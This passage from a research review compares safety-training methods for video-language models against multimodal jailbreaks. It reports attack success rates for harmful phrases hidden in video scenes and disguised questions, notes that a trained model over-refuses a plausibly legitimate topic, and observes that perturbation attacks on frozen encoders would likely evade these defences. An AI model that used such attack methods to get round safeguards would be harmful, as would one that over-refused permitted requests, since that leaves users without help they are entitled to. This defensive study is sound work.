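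To test the method, they built VA-SafetyBench, which converts an image test covering eight kinds of harm to video and audio. The video part includes five-second generated scenes, clips that show the harmful phrase one word at a time, and scenes followed by the whole phrase on screen. The accompanying question hides the harm by mentioning only an activity or a product. The table gives attack success rates on Qwen2-VL-7B, with accuracy on MVBench, a test of ordinary video understanding, in the last column:

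| Training | Text only | Scene | Words | Scene and phrase | MVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 20.2% | 40.7% | 71.1% | 63.6% |
| Fine-tuning on text | 4.3% | 4.4% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 61.9% |
| Fine-tuning with SEA | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 62.3% |
| DPO on text | 2.8% | 3.7% | 12.6% | 14.0% | 62.7% |
| DPO with SEA | 1.8% | 0.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 63.0% |

The paper's comparison of training methods lists much higher rates for the untrained model, including 64.4% for scenes. These rates contradict two of the paper's other tables and appear to be results from a different experiment placed in the wrong columns, so the table here uses the lower figures.

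Text training alone removed about four-fifths of the strongest attack's successes, so its effect carried over to video quite well in this model. SEA closed most of the remaining gap. Text training carried over less well in LLaVA-1.5, an image model, where fine-tuning on text lowered the success rate of a similar attack only from 62.8% to 37.7%.

VA-SafetyBench favors SEA because its test questions are worded like SEA's training requests. Both replace a harmful phrase with "this activity" or similar words, so the model may have learned to distrust that wording. Lu and colleagues did not measure how often the model refuses harmless requests of the same form, such as a question about "the activity in the video" when the video shows someone baking. In one of their examples, the video ends with the phrase "enhance military technologies" and the trained model refuses to discuss the subject at all,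 which hints that it refuses too much. The MVBench scores show only that the model still answers ordinary questions.

### Newer methods and a laboratory's account

Some work from 2026 avoids training, including Zhang and colleagues' prompt and Risk Awareness Injection. MARS, by D'Incà and colleagues, also requires no training. It takes a refusal direction from text examples and uses it to push the model's internal states towards refusal when an image or video seems unsafe.

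A simple push does not work, because in some models any picture moves the internal state towards refusal. With the adjustment applied at one layer of Gemma 3, the model rejected 96.4% of safe images. MARS corrects this by running randomly coloured images through the model, averaging the resulting states, and subtracting that average μ from each new state h:

s = max(0, (h − μ) · d) d,

where d is the refusal direction. Take d = (0.6, 0.8) and μ = (2, 1). A safe picture with the state (1.5, 0.5) scores 1.3 before the subtraction, which would trigger a push, and −0.7 after it, which does not. An unsafe one at (3, 1) still scores 0.6 after the subtraction.

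On a set of video attacks, MARS raised Qwen3-VL's refusals by 59.4%. D'Incà and colleagues conclude that the models already have much of the safety knowledge they need. However, their formula sets the length of the push by the distance to typical accepted or refused text examples, not by the score. A harmless video that scores barely above zero is therefore pushed as far as a clearly harmful one at the same distance.

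NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a general-purpose model for text, images, video and audio, which goes through seven stages of supervised training and then reinforcement learning to improve reasoning and safety. The first stage to combine all the media used 30.5 million examples, of which about 14,000 were for text safety and 9,000 for image safety, together less than 0.1%. Nearly two million of the examples were for video, but the paper lists no category for video safety. The next stage added 45,000 safety examples from the training mixture of another Nemotron model, but the paper does not break them down by medium. During supervised training, NVIDIA therefore appears to rely largely on safety carrying over from text and images to video.

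### Comparing the three training methods

The methods used different base models, tests and judges, so their headline gains do not rank them. They can be compared on what they need and what their developers checked:

| | VideoSafety-R1 | SafeVid | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data | 46,000 video examples | 350,000 answer pairs on 12,377 videos | 3,000 text examples |
| General ability | Average loss of 0.7 points on five video tests | Reasoning score down 5% to 13% | Loss of 0.7 to 1.4 points on MVBench |
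| False refusals | 0.8% to 13.4% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Transfer to unseen attacks | Strong on image attacks and questions written into the video | Strong on some image attacks, uneven on text | Strong on real video files, after training on none |

SEA is the obvious choice for a developer with little data, and it can be repeated for a new kind of input as soon as an encoder exists. VideoSafety-R1 has the best evidence, mainly because Sun and colleagues tested it on 3,800 harmless questions, including some paired with harmful footage, where overcaution is most likely. SafeVid's preferred answers are the most ambitious because they aim to guide the user, but without a test on harmless requests, an operator cannot know whether its safety gains came with more overcaution.

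All three depend on models to write the training data and judge the results. Qwen models labelled the clips, wrote the questions and graded the answers for VideoSafety-R1. GPT-4 wrote SafeVid's preferred answers and GPT-4o graded the results, so a trained model could score higher by adopting a style that the judge favours. Sun and colleagues checked their judge against people on 114 answers. The judge agreed with them on 92.1%, but rated about seven of the 61 harmful answers as safe. All the checked answers came from an untrained model, so the judge's error rate may differ on the longer, more formulaic answers of trained models.

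The ranking of two models can depend on the test. On SafeVidBench's basic set, Qwen2.5-VL-7B without additional safety training gave more safe answers than GPT-4o, 77% to 55.3%. On the harmful pairs in VideoSafetyEval, GPT-4o led 73% to 57.3%.

The trained video models had at most about 7 billion parameters. Larger models may gain less from safety training, because Sun and colleagues found that adding video reduced safety less in larger models of the same family. The relative drop was 30% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 13.1% for the 72-billion-parameter version. The clips were also short, and VideoSafety-R1's results cover only videos of up to six minutes.

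None of the three papers reports a test on video with computed pixel perturbations. Their methods probably offer little protection against these perturbations because they leave the vision encoder unchanged. VideoSafety-R1 trains the language model and the alarm tokens, SafeVid keeps the encoder frozen, and SEA bypasses it. The encoder would therefore produce the same misleading output from a perturbed clip after training as before. An attacker using a method like TVA, which needs only the encoder, would not even have to obtain the safety-trained model. None of the three methods includes adversarial training, which targets the encoder's vulnerability to perturbations.
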